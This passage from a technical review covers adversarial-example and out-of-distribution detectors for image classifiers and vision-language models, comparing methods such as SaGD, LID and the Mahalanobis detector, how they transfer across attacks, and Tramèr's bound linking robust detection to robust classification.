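In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images greatly reduced the accuracy of OOD detectors. They proposed the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), which learns to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones using attacked versions of both. According to Li and colleagues, ATD's structure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. ATD also needs a separate set of outliers for training. Li and colleagues used photographs of food when they tested it.

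Their own method, Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense (SaGD), doesn't need outliers, but it does require training the classifier in a special way:

- The network learns to place images on a sphere, where each class gathers around one direction, and also in a hyperbolic space, which suits classes that form a hierarchy.
- It trains on images altered by the Jitter attack, which adds random noise to its objective and is designed to reduce the change once the label is wrong.
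- At each step, it looks for nearby weights that give a higher loss and updates the network using the gradient there. This steers training away from "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot.

After training, the OOD score is simply the distance from the input's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

Li and colleagues attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, with a budget of 8/255. The table compares the two defences with the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier. CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, and the results are averages over six OOD collections. Detection rates are for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the last row averages the clean condition and five attacks.

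| Condition | Mahalanobis, AUROC (%) | ATD, AUROC (%) | SaGD, AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis, detected (%) | ATD, detected (%) | SaGD, detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.84 | 94.15 | 95.77 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| PGD | 73.58 | 79.63 | 94.70 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 71.3 |
| FGSM | 73.55 | 90.70 | 92.99 | 25.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 72.53 | 79.69 | 95.80 | 23.8 | 43.2 | 77.7 |
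| Average of all six conditions | 77.48 | 87.36 | 94.83 | 35.1 | 57.4 | 72.3 |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the three without an attack, but it loses most of its detection ability under attack. Part of the reason may be that it gives attacked images a high distance, which is the behaviour Lorenz and colleagues reward. This test requires it to accept attacked images of cats, and a high distance would make them hard to tell from images of house numbers.

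With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SaGD reached an average AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 77.4% for ATD, but it still detected only half of the unfamiliar images.

SaGD gets most of its robustness from training on attacked images. Removing those images cut its average detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.3% to 26.7%, while removing the sharpness step cut it only to 67.7%. The choice of training attack also mattered a great deal. When PGD replaced Jitter, the average AUROC was only 71.7%.

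Li and colleagues also tested what they call adaptive attacks: longer PGD attacks that adjust their own step size, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. SaGD kept an AUROC of at least 93.0%, while ATD's fell as low as 83.9%. "Adaptive" here means that the attack adapts its search, not that it targets the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues note that attacks on an OOD detector generally follow the gradient of its score. Li and colleagues describe no such attack on SaGD's nearest-neighbour distance, although an attacker could add that distance to the objective fairly easily. The results show that SaGD withstands strong general attacks, but an attack on the score itself would be a much better test of robust OOD detection.

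### Checking whether a prediction is stable

Kalita and Singh took the opposite view of the attacked cat and tried to flag it. Their stability check applies six mild changes to each image: a rotation by two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a little blur and JPEG compression. If S is the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the classifier's highest confidence, the consistency score is

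C = ½S + ½(1 − D).

If a photograph of a cat keeps its label in all six versions and its confidence changes by 0.02 on average, its score is 0.99. If an attacked image keeps its label in only three versions and its confidence changes by 0.2, its score is 0.65.

Kalita and Singh proved that one of these changes can alter the label only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most √2 times the length of the shift it causes in the logits. For example, a shift of length 3 can't change the label if the gap is 5, because √2 × 3 is about 4.2. On clean images, the gap already indicates which predictions are fragile, so the extra checks add little. In every family of models they tested, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes.

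An attack is different because it widens the gap in favour of the wrong class. Blur or compression may undo part of the alteration and reveal that the prediction is unstable. Kalita and Singh predicted before their experiments that consistency would beat softmax confidence against attacks. The table of AUROCs shows that it did so in all 42 runs at every budget. "Feature drift" measures how far the features in the last hidden layer move under the same six changes.

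| Score | PGD, 2/255 (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Consistency, six changes | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency, noise only | 58.3 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Feature drift | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

Consistency got worse at detecting attacks as the attack budget grew, whereas the Mahalanobis score got better on the same attacks. A larger budget allows a wider logit gap, which probably makes the wrong label harder to change.

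The table also shows the conflict that Lorenz and colleagues described. Feature drift was the best of these scores against PGD but the worst on unfamiliar images. Adding only noise worked best on house numbers but was almost useless against the larger attacks. The six-change version is also slow, since it needs seven passes through the network and took 8 to 15 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

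For their adaptive attack, Kalita and Singh maximised

L(x′, y) − λ · R(x′),

where L is the classification loss for the true label y and R measures how much the prediction changes under the six operations. A larger λ makes the attacker put more weight on stability. At a budget of 8/255, the heavy penalty of λ = 5 reduced the AUROC to 5%, but only 9% of the attacks changed the label, much as at 4/255. Most of the images that passed as normal were therefore still correctly classified. Among these attacked images, the consistency score could still tell wrong predictions from correct ones, with an AUROC of 86% at the smaller budget and 82% at the larger one.

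The setting λ = 1 was more dangerous. At 8/255, it changed 86% of the labels and reduced the AUROC from 76% to 67%, leaving the detector somewhat able to find attacks but far too weak to rely on.

The objective may explain why the heavier penalty did so badly. R favors stability in the image's current label, which at the start is usually the correct one, so the penalty holds the image in its original class until the other term pushes it out. An attacker could instead look for one wrong label that all six versions share, much as Carlini and Wagner evaded dropout uncertainty by fooling many frozen versions of a network at once. The low success rate at λ = 5 is therefore weak evidence that evasion is difficult.

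### Detectors for vision-language models

Some recent detectors protect vision-language models such as CLIP, which convert images and text into vectors in a shared space. A user can classify a picture without training the model further, by comparing the picture's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. But an attacker can alter the picture so that a wrong caption matches best.

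GeoDetect (Hasanebrahimi et al., 2026) applies the older feature-space scores to these models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes it as using signals such as nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and LID. GeoDetect also keeps the off-manifold hypothesis, but applies it to spaces where vectors spread unevenly across directions.

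Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector measures how well an image matches 70 general captions, rather than relying only on where the image's vector lies. The captions fall into seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, which need not correspond to the classifier's own labels. The detector summarises the matches in 43 numbers. Some describe how strongly the image matches each category, and others measure whether captions with similar meanings get similar scores. Two are squared Mahalanobis distances, which measure how unusual the matches are within the two strongest categories. The detector also checks whether the image's vector and its matches stay stable under small shifts, blur and changes of contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

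In tests on three image datasets and three CLIP-style models, the method's AUROC was between 91.0% and 99.95% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks, its AUROC was still between 90.1% and 99.8%. One of these attacks bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, so the detector had learned more than the patterns specific to PGD.

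Stability was again a useful signal. With category measures alone, the detector caught 74.1% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the two stability measures raised this to 88.3%, and using the full set of measures raised it to 92.9%. The altered copies make the detector slower than the geometric scores, at about 29 milliseconds per image compared with 6 for GeoDetect's Mahalanobis score.

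Vashagh and Razavi-Far then ran attacks that took each detector into account, generating separate images for their own detector and for four geometric ones. The table shows AUROC averaged over versions of the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and bending attacks. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Detector under detector-aware attack | CIFAR-10, AUROC (%) | STL-10, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
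| Nearest-neighbour distance | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Kernel density | 68.9 | 75.2 |
| LID | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Response profile | 79.3 | 83.8 |

The response profile did best against the detector-aware attacks, but it had averaged more than 98% on both datasets against ordinary versions of the same three attacks, with a similar model. The comparison is hard to interpret because Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report the objective of the detector-aware attacks or what share of them changed the label. The response profile might also have scored higher simply because 43 measurements are harder to optimise against than one distance.

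These experiments cover only attacked images. OOD detection for vision-language models has developed largely separately, with methods such as maximum concept matching, which classifies an image as familiar or unfamiliar by how closely it matches the known class names. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test whether their response profiles could also detect OOD images.

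## Why detectors tuned on one attack missed others

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector lost little when they trained it on PGD and tested it on other attacks. The older detectors have a more mixed record. KD+BU, LID and the full Mahalanobis detector all combine several scores with a logistic regression, which learns its weights from examples of abnormal inputs. A defender can't know which attack an adversary will use, so the examples usually come from an attack that is quick to run. Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested how well detectors tuned on images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) caught other attacks.

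### Results after tuning on FGSM

Ma and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. In the table, "seen" means they tuned the detector on the same attack they tested it on, and "unseen" means they tuned it on fast gradient images. BIM-b is the version of BIM that continues past the decision boundary.

| AUROC (%) | BIM-b, seen | BIM-b, unseen | JSMA, seen | JSMA, unseen | Carlini-Wagner, seen | Carlini-Wagner, unseen |
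|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.70 | 89.71 | 85.77 | 85.72 | 91.35 | 91.22 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 97.32 | 2.65 | 87.36 | 86.79 | 91.39 | 91.27 |
| LID | 99.78 | 91.61 | 95.87 | 89.93 | 98.94 | 93.32 |

Most of these results hold on unseen attacks. Density and uncertainty lose less than a point of AUROC on JSMA and Carlini-Wagner images. LID loses about six points on each but still has the highest AUROC on every unseen attack. It detects the unseen Carlini-Wagner images better than the fast gradient images it was tuned on, where its AUROC is 82.38%. The only sharp drop is for dropout uncertainty on BIM-b.

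Lee and colleagues repeated the test with two networks and three datasets. Their density detector used softmax confidence instead of dropout uncertainty, so they didn't test the original KD+BU. The table shows how many AUROC points each detector lost when they tuned it on FGSM rather than on the attack being tested. The averages cover all six network-dataset combinations.

| Points of AUROC lost | BIM, average | BIM, worst | DeepFool, average | DeepFool, worst | Carlini-Wagner, average | Carlini-Wagner, worst |
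|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density with softmax confidence | 36.5 | 93.7 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| LID | 14.2 | 41.1 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.7 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The density detector did worst on BIM with DenseNet and CIFAR-10, where its AUROC fell from 96.80% to 3.10%. LID did worst on BIM with ResNet and CIFAR-100, where its AUROC fell from 96.89% to 55.82%, but with ResNet and CIFAR-10 it fell by less than one percentage point on the same attack.

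The Mahalanobis detector transferred well to BIM in every combination, and to the Carlini-Wagner attack in nearly all of them. With ResNet and CIFAR-10, tuning on FGSM lowered its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner images from 95.84% to 93.90%. With DenseNet and CIFAR-10, tuning on FGSM did not lower its AUROC on either Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool images. It transferred poorly to DeepFool with ResNet, where its AUROC fell from 91.57% to 78.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.73% to 72.20% on SVHN. Kamoi and Kobayashi, who built on the original code, saw similar falls, to 80.6% and 73.9%.

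A detector can score low on an unseen attack because its tuning transferred poorly or because the attack is hard to detect even for a detector tuned on it. With DenseNet and CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector scored 83.4% on DeepFool whichever attack it was tuned on, so DeepFool was hard to detect there. With ResNet and SVHN, tuning on DeepFool gave 95.73%, so the layers contained the necessary information, but the detector did not use it when tuned on FGSM.

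### Tuning on attacks to detect OOD inputs

Lee and colleagues also tuned their detector on FGSM images for the OOD tests. A user may have no OOD images to tune on but can always attack images they already have. Lee and colleagues wrote that the method keeps its performance when tuned this way. The next table gives the detection rates with ResNet at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Training data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images (%) | Tuned on FGSM images (%) |
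|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 94.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The claim holds for many of these pairs but clearly not for CIFAR-100, where the detector went from catching more than nine in ten house-number images to catching fewer than half. Across all 18 combinations, including those with DenseNet, the change lowered detection by less than two points in 12 and by more than 20 points in five.

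Lee and colleagues also reported that their detector tuned on FGSM even outperformed ODIN tuned on OOD images. By detection rate, it did so in 15 of the 18 cases. The three exceptions all used house numbers as the OOD inputs. In the worst of them, with ResNet and CIFAR-100, ODIN caught 62.7% of the OOD inputs.

The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Kamoi and Kobayashi matched the original AUROC for house numbers on both CIFAR ResNets when they tuned on OOD images, but not when they tuned on FGSM. With FGSM tuning, they got 67.5% instead of the original 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network, and 93.2% instead of 84.4% for the CIFAR-100 network.

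FGSM may be too easy to tune on. The Mahalanobis detector separates FGSM images from normal ones almost perfectly on these networks, so many sets of weights must do about equally well on the tuning data. Small differences between runs could then determine which set the regression produces, and sets that give similar results on FGSM images may give very different results on images of house numbers.

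### A score that reverses

A detector with an AUROC of 2.65% isn't short of information. It has ranked the images almost perfectly in the wrong order.

A logistic regression on a single score can only keep that score's ranking or reverse it. On the same test images, its AUROC must therefore be either some value A or 100% − A. The two results for dropout uncertainty on BIM-b, 97.32% and 2.65%, add up to 99.97%. (Kernel density is also a single score, so reversal can't explain its smaller fall from 98.70% to 89.71%. Ma and colleagues rescaled the unseen images to fit the training data, which may have played a part.)

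Uncertainty usually rises under FGSM, so a regression tuned on that attack treats higher uncertainty as a sign of an adversarial input. But Feinman and colleagues found that uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of BIM-b images, so the regression scores these images as exceptionally safe.

Adding a second score doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a detector combines standardised uncertainty u and standardised log density d into one score, where a higher value means more suspicious. Suppose also that tuning on FGSM gives 3u − d, while tuning on BIM-b gives −u − d.

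| Image | u | d | Tuned on FGSM: 3u − d | Tuned on BIM-b: −u − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Normal image B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| FGSM image | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| BIM-b image | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

The detector tuned on FGSM easily catches the FGSM image but ranks the BIM-b image as the safest of the four. Its weight on density has the right sign, and density alone would have separated both attacked images from the normal ones. But its weight on uncertainty has the wrong sign for BIM-b, so low uncertainty takes 3 away from that image's score, more than the 1 that low density adds. A detector tuned on BIM-b makes the opposite mistake and scores the FGSM image too low.

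On BIM attacks against DenseNet with CIFAR-10, the density detector tested by Lee and colleagues had an AUROC of 96.80% when tuned on BIM and 3.10% when tuned on FGSM. With ResNet and CIFAR-10, the figures were 82.28% and 16.16%. Each pair adds up to nearly 100%, as it would if tuning on FGSM had reversed the detector's ranking of inputs. The detector combined density with softmax confidence, which BIM can push well above its normal level.

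Kamoi and Kobayashi caused the same failure by adding a score to a detector that had worked. With DenseNet and CIFAR-100, their single-Gaussian version of the Mahalanobis detector, tuned on FGSM, reached an AUROC of 98.1% on BIM. Adding ODIN's softmax score to the regression lowered it to 9.0%. When the detector was tuned and tested on DeepFool, the same addition raised the AUROC from 76.9% to 84.4%, so it would have looked like an improvement to anyone who tested only on the attack used for tuning. In the other five combinations of network and dataset, the AUROC on BIM stayed at 94.0% or higher.

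A detector can avoid this problem by measuring how far a score departs from normal in either direction. In the example, the absolute value of u is 0.2 for both normal images, 1.5 for the FGSM image and 1.0 for the BIM-b image, so a single threshold can catch both attacks.

Reversal explains the worst failures well but is a weaker explanation for the Mahalanobis detector's poor result on DeepFool. The AUROC there was 72.20%, well above the 50% expected by chance, so the detector still ranked most pairs of attacked and unattacked inputs in the right order.

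### Layer weights and the size of the nudge

For a given network and set of test images, tuning changes only the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights and the size ε of the perturbation it adds to each image before scoring. One or both of these must cause its 23.5-point loss on DeepFool.

The best layer for detection depends on the input. In a DenseNet that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, earlier blocks often did better than the last one, for example on DeepFool, TinyImageNet and LSUN images. If a regression tuned on FGSM favours other layers, it will give little weight to the scores that reveal DeepFool. Cohen and colleagues' results with NNIF support this account. NNIF tuned on FGSM did much worse on Carlini-Wagner images when it used every layer than when it used only the last hidden one.

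The best size for the nudge, ε, also varies by attack. *SpectralDefense* (2021) compared the method with its own frequency-based detector and set ε separately for each attack, as the original method recommends. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.002 for FGSM and 0.00005 for DeepFool, PGD and BIM. A detector tuned on FGSM would therefore nudge DeepFool images 40 times as far as one tuned on DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, the values ranged from 0.0001 for Carlini-Wagner to 0.01 for PGD and BIM.

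A large nudge can unexpectedly help detect OOD inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi increased ε step by step for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The average distance of the house-number images first fell, as intended, then rose steeply because the nudge had overshot. At ε = 0.01, it was far above its original value, while the average for CIFAR-10 images was still below its original value. This raised the AUROC from 98.37% to 99.14%. The improvement came from increasing the distance of unfamiliar images, which a nudge chosen for FGSM images might not do.

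Lee and colleagues tuned the nudge and the weights together, so their results can't show which caused more of the loss. Either way, the best explanation for the Mahalanobis detector's failures is that its settings were fitted to the attack used for tuning.

### Attack strength

Attack strength also affects detection. Earlier work by Lu and colleagues found that LID detects attacks less well as attack confidence rises, even when the detector is tuned on each confidence level. *MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors on several attacks at once, reports a similar effect for PGD attacks on MNIST. When the limit on the L1 size of the change to the image rose from 5 to 20, LID's AUROC fell from 88.1% to 77.7% in a test that combined attacks with four different objectives.

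The effect of attack strength depended on the objective. With the usual classification loss, the AUROC fell from 89.6% to 83.8%, but with an objective based on the Gini index it started at 88.4% and ended at 90.1%. The Mahalanobis score usually works better against stronger attacks, since Kalita and Singh found that it detected PGD better at larger budgets. A detector tuned at one strength may therefore do better or worse at another, depending on the score and the attack.

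Attack strength alone doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' results. DeepFool and the usual form of the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for small changes and stop near the decision boundary. If only strength mattered, a detector tuned on FGSM should have similar trouble with both. With ResNet on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector lost 23.5 points on DeepFool but only 5.4 on Carlini-Wagner. With the same network on CIFAR-10, it lost 13.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

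Tuning on some attacks can also cause false alarms. In the experiments in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, LID trained on attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner often flagged normal images on every dataset except MNIST. It was also ineffective against attacks that made very small changes.

### Whether attacks and OOD inputs disturb different layers

Tuning on FGSM hurt the detection of some OOD inputs much more than others. With ResNet and CIFAR-10, it lowered the detection rate by 20.6 points for house numbers but by less than two for TinyImageNet and LSUN. With DenseNet and CIFAR-100, the rate for house numbers fell from 82.5% to 62.2%, while the rate for LSUN scenes stayed at 91.4%. This is evidence against the idea that attacks and OOD inputs disturb different layers, so that weights tuned on one can't suit the other. If that were the reason, tuning on FGSM should have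 hurt the detection of OOD inputs in general.

The block-by-block scores don't support a simple division either. DeepFool images resembled TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs in that early layers often detected them best.

An OOD dataset can differ more from another OOD dataset than from adversarial images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a detector tuned on images of house numbers had an AUROC of 43.4% on LSUN scenes, while one tuned on FGSM-attacked images of familiar objects had 65.4%. Inputs probably differ in which layers they disturb, but these results don't show a division between attacks and OOD inputs.

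### Re-tests on other attacks

LID did much worse in an early re-test than in its original experiments. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) tuned LID on FGSM and tested it on Carlini-Wagner images. The scores, apparently AUROCs, were 66.05% on CIFAR-10, 75.16% on SVHN and 29.05% on MNIST. Ma and colleagues had reported 93.32% on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of test. Like most re-tests, this one appeared in a paper promoting a rival detector.

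In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians on clean images and tested it on a much wider range of attacks. They compared it with their own detector, which checks whether an image's neighbours in feature space change when every pixel value is rounded to a nearby prime number. The table shows how accurately each detector sorted clean from attacked images with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

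| Attack | Mahalanobis, accuracy (%) | Kaul and colleagues' detector, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.3 | 97.8 |
| Square (random search without gradients) | 89.2 | 97.6 |
| Patch | 86.4 | 98.0 |
| FGSM | 73.8 | 98.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| AutoAttack | 68.9 | 97.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 68.3 | 97.6 |
| A few changed pixels | 51.7 | 97.0 |
| Rotation | 50.3 | 95.9 |
| Frequency changes | 49.9 | 95.1 |
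| Blur | 49.8 | 85.7 |

The Mahalanobis detector was no better than guessing on the last four attacks, assuming half of the images were clean. Even Auto-PGD, a close relative of PGD, reduced its accuracy by 23 points. However, a badly placed threshold can make accuracy low even if the detector's score ranks the images fairly well.

Kaul and colleagues also tried three attacks from 2023 and 2024 and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.67 on all three, which is also what flagging every image would score on an even mix of clean and attacked images. With the ResNet, the detector scored between 0.31 and 0.67.

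Some newer detectors that train on attacks transfer better, according to their developers. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses properties of the image instead of the classifier's activations. It reached an average AUROC of 99.42% over 16 tests in which the training attacks differed from the test attacks.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) found that its detector transferred best between attacks of the same family. After training on FGSM alone, the detector was 99.80% accurate on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, which the paper groups with physical perturbations, its F1 score averaged over clean and attacked images was 84.39%. Training on TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM, instead raised the TIPIM score to 98.12%.

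### Fitting on clean images only

A detector fitted only on clean images can't learn the wrong sign or favour the wrong layers for an attack, but the results from Kaul and colleagues suggest that it can still detect some attacks well and others poorly. Lorenz and colleagues had found the same unevenness in the simplified Mahalanobis score, which was the best of 16 detectors against PGD but near chance on FGSM and DeepFool for CIFAR-100. By comparison, the full detector tuned on FGSM had an AUROC of 81.95% on DeepFool with ResNet and CIFAR-100, although the two studies used different networks and attack settings.

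A closer comparison is possible for house numbers and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the Mahalanobis detector | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, clean images only | 93.9 |
| Full detector tuned on FGSM, Lee and colleagues | 95.5 |
| Full detector tuned on FGSM, Kamoi and Kobayashi | 67.5 |
| Full detector tuned on house numbers | 99.1 |

Tuning on the wrong kind of input helped slightly in one run and made detection much worse in the other. The version fitted on clean images never performs as well as a well-tuned detector, but it avoids the worst failures, so it is a reasonable choice for a defender who doesn't know what kind of input to expect.

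In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fit the class means and covariances on clean images alone. Their estimator uses the most compact subset of the data, so a few corrupted images can't distort the fit. They then use attack examples to train a classifier on the resulting distance. Because the classifier's only input is a single number, the choice of attack examples can't make it weight the layers badly.

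*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also calibrates on clean images only, but it tests batches instead of single images. It compares a batch with a clean reference set by measuring how widely the features spread and how each image's features vary under random noise. It squares the difference in spread, so it reacts whether attacked features are more or less spread out than normal. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the batch and the reference set together and recalculates the statistic, which limits false alarms to a chosen rate, here 5%.

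With batches of ten PGD images at a budget of 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every batch, while SAMMD flagged 29%. USAD still flagged 82% when the attacker also tried to reduce the USAD statistic. But it needs a reasonable share of attacked images, and it flagged only 35% of batches of 50 when 80% of the images were clean. Zhou and colleagues did not compare USAD directly with LID, and they note that harmless changes in the data can also trigger it.

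## Theoretical limits on detection

Fitting a detector on clean images avoids the errors of tuning on one attack, but an attacker can still search for images that the detector misses. Many researchers turned to detection because rejecting an attacked image seemed easier than labelling it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector that withstands every change up to a size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, though the classifier may take too long to run in practice.

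### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything.

Suppose ε is 8/255 in L∞, so no pixel value may change by more than eight of the 255 steps in an image file. Let x be a photograph of a dog on which the system is robust at this distance. An attacker who may use only half the distance changes the pixel values by up to four steps each, which gives the image x̂. The new classifier sees only x̂ and works as follows:

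1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier returns the system's label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within four steps of x̂ for one that the system accepts.
3. It returns the system's label for that image, x′.

In the first step, the label must be "dog" because x̂ is within eight steps of x. In the second step, the search always finds something, because the original photograph is within four steps of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may come across a different image first, but the triangle inequality guarantees that its label is right too:

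d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255.

For example, if a pixel value is 100 in the original and 104 in the attacked image, it can't be more than 108 in x′. The system has accepted x′ and never gives a wrong label to an image this close to x, so it must have labelled x′ "dog".

If the system is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the new classifier is correct on at least 90% of images under any attack of up to 4/255. The same proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

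Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input and rejects the input if any image there gets a different label. Suppose an attack changes an image of a dog by ε, and the classifier labels the result "cat". The image halfway between the two is only ε/2 from the original, so a robust classifier still labels it "dog". It is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, so the detector finds the different label and rejects the attacked image. The detector also raises false alarms, because it rejects clean images on which the classifier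 isn't robust.

### What the proof leaves open

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take nine values within four steps of its original value, so an exhaustive search would have to check about 10^2931 images. A cleverer search might be faster, but for a neural network that search is a hard optimisation problem with no guarantee of success. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast robust detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust at half the distance.

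Tramèr argued that such a detector would still be surprising. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can give a network perfect robust accuracy on its training set, but not on new images. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at test time to make a classifier more robust. Tramèr acknowledged that this evidence doesn't prove it impossible.

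Earlier results on how much data robust classification requires also apply to detection, with the distance adjusted by a factor of two, but results on how much computation it requires do not. The proof doesn't apply directly to adversarial patches because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

A detector that catches only oblivious attacks isn't robust in Tramèr's sense, so it doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists. Such a detector may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it.

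### The check on 14 published detectors

Tramèr used the result to check whether published claims were plausible. For each of 14 detectors, he estimated the robust accuracy it would have if its claims held against every attack of the size tested, and compared this with the best robust accuracy known for a classifier against attacks half that size. When a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false alarms, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. JTLA, for example, had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% respectively on CIFAR-10, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56%.

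For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied robust accuracy was higher than that of the best classifier. KD+BU, LID and the Mahalanobis detector were among them, but the sample did not include DkNN. The table also includes JTLA and Odds, both of which Kaya and colleagues later attacked with SIA.

| Detector | Data and size of change, ε | Implied robust accuracy, at least (%) | Best classifier at ε/2 (%) |
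|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| JTLA | MNIST, L2 of 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| Odds | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66 | 79 |

The result for JTLA on MNIST is the least believable because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace an image of a 3 with a real image of an 8.

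Tramèr's description of all 12 results as far beyond the state of the art is too strong for KD+BU, which is seven points ahead, and for a detector tested on ImageNet, which is ahead by 7% to 5%. Applying the check also means treating results on a few fixed attacks as if they covered every possible attack, which is a bolder claim than some researchers made. Ma and colleagues, for example, had said that LID was not intended as a defence. The check does show how implausible it would be for those results to hold against all attacks, and attackers have since evaded several of these detectors, including LID.

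Robust classifiers have improved since then, but they still fall short of the 81% robust accuracy implied by the Mahalanobis result at 10/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy on the public leaderboard RobustBench was 71% in 2023, after training with 50 million synthetic images, and leading models in 2025 reached roughly 75%. Their accuracy can't be higher at 10/255, since a larger limit only gives the attacker more options. The seven-point gap for KD+BU is small enough that newer classifiers may have closed it.

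Tramèr also looked at certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven and so can't be overestimated because of a weak attack. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. The theory predicts this pattern, but Tramèr considered the comparison less meaningful here because inefficient methods could plausibly improve certified results.

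### What a classifier's features leave out

Tramèr's proof doesn't cover OOD inputs because it requires a correctly labelled original close to the attacked image, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object has no such original. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate reason to expect failures on OOD inputs. A classifier learns features that separate the classes it knows, and these features may not capture what makes a new object different.

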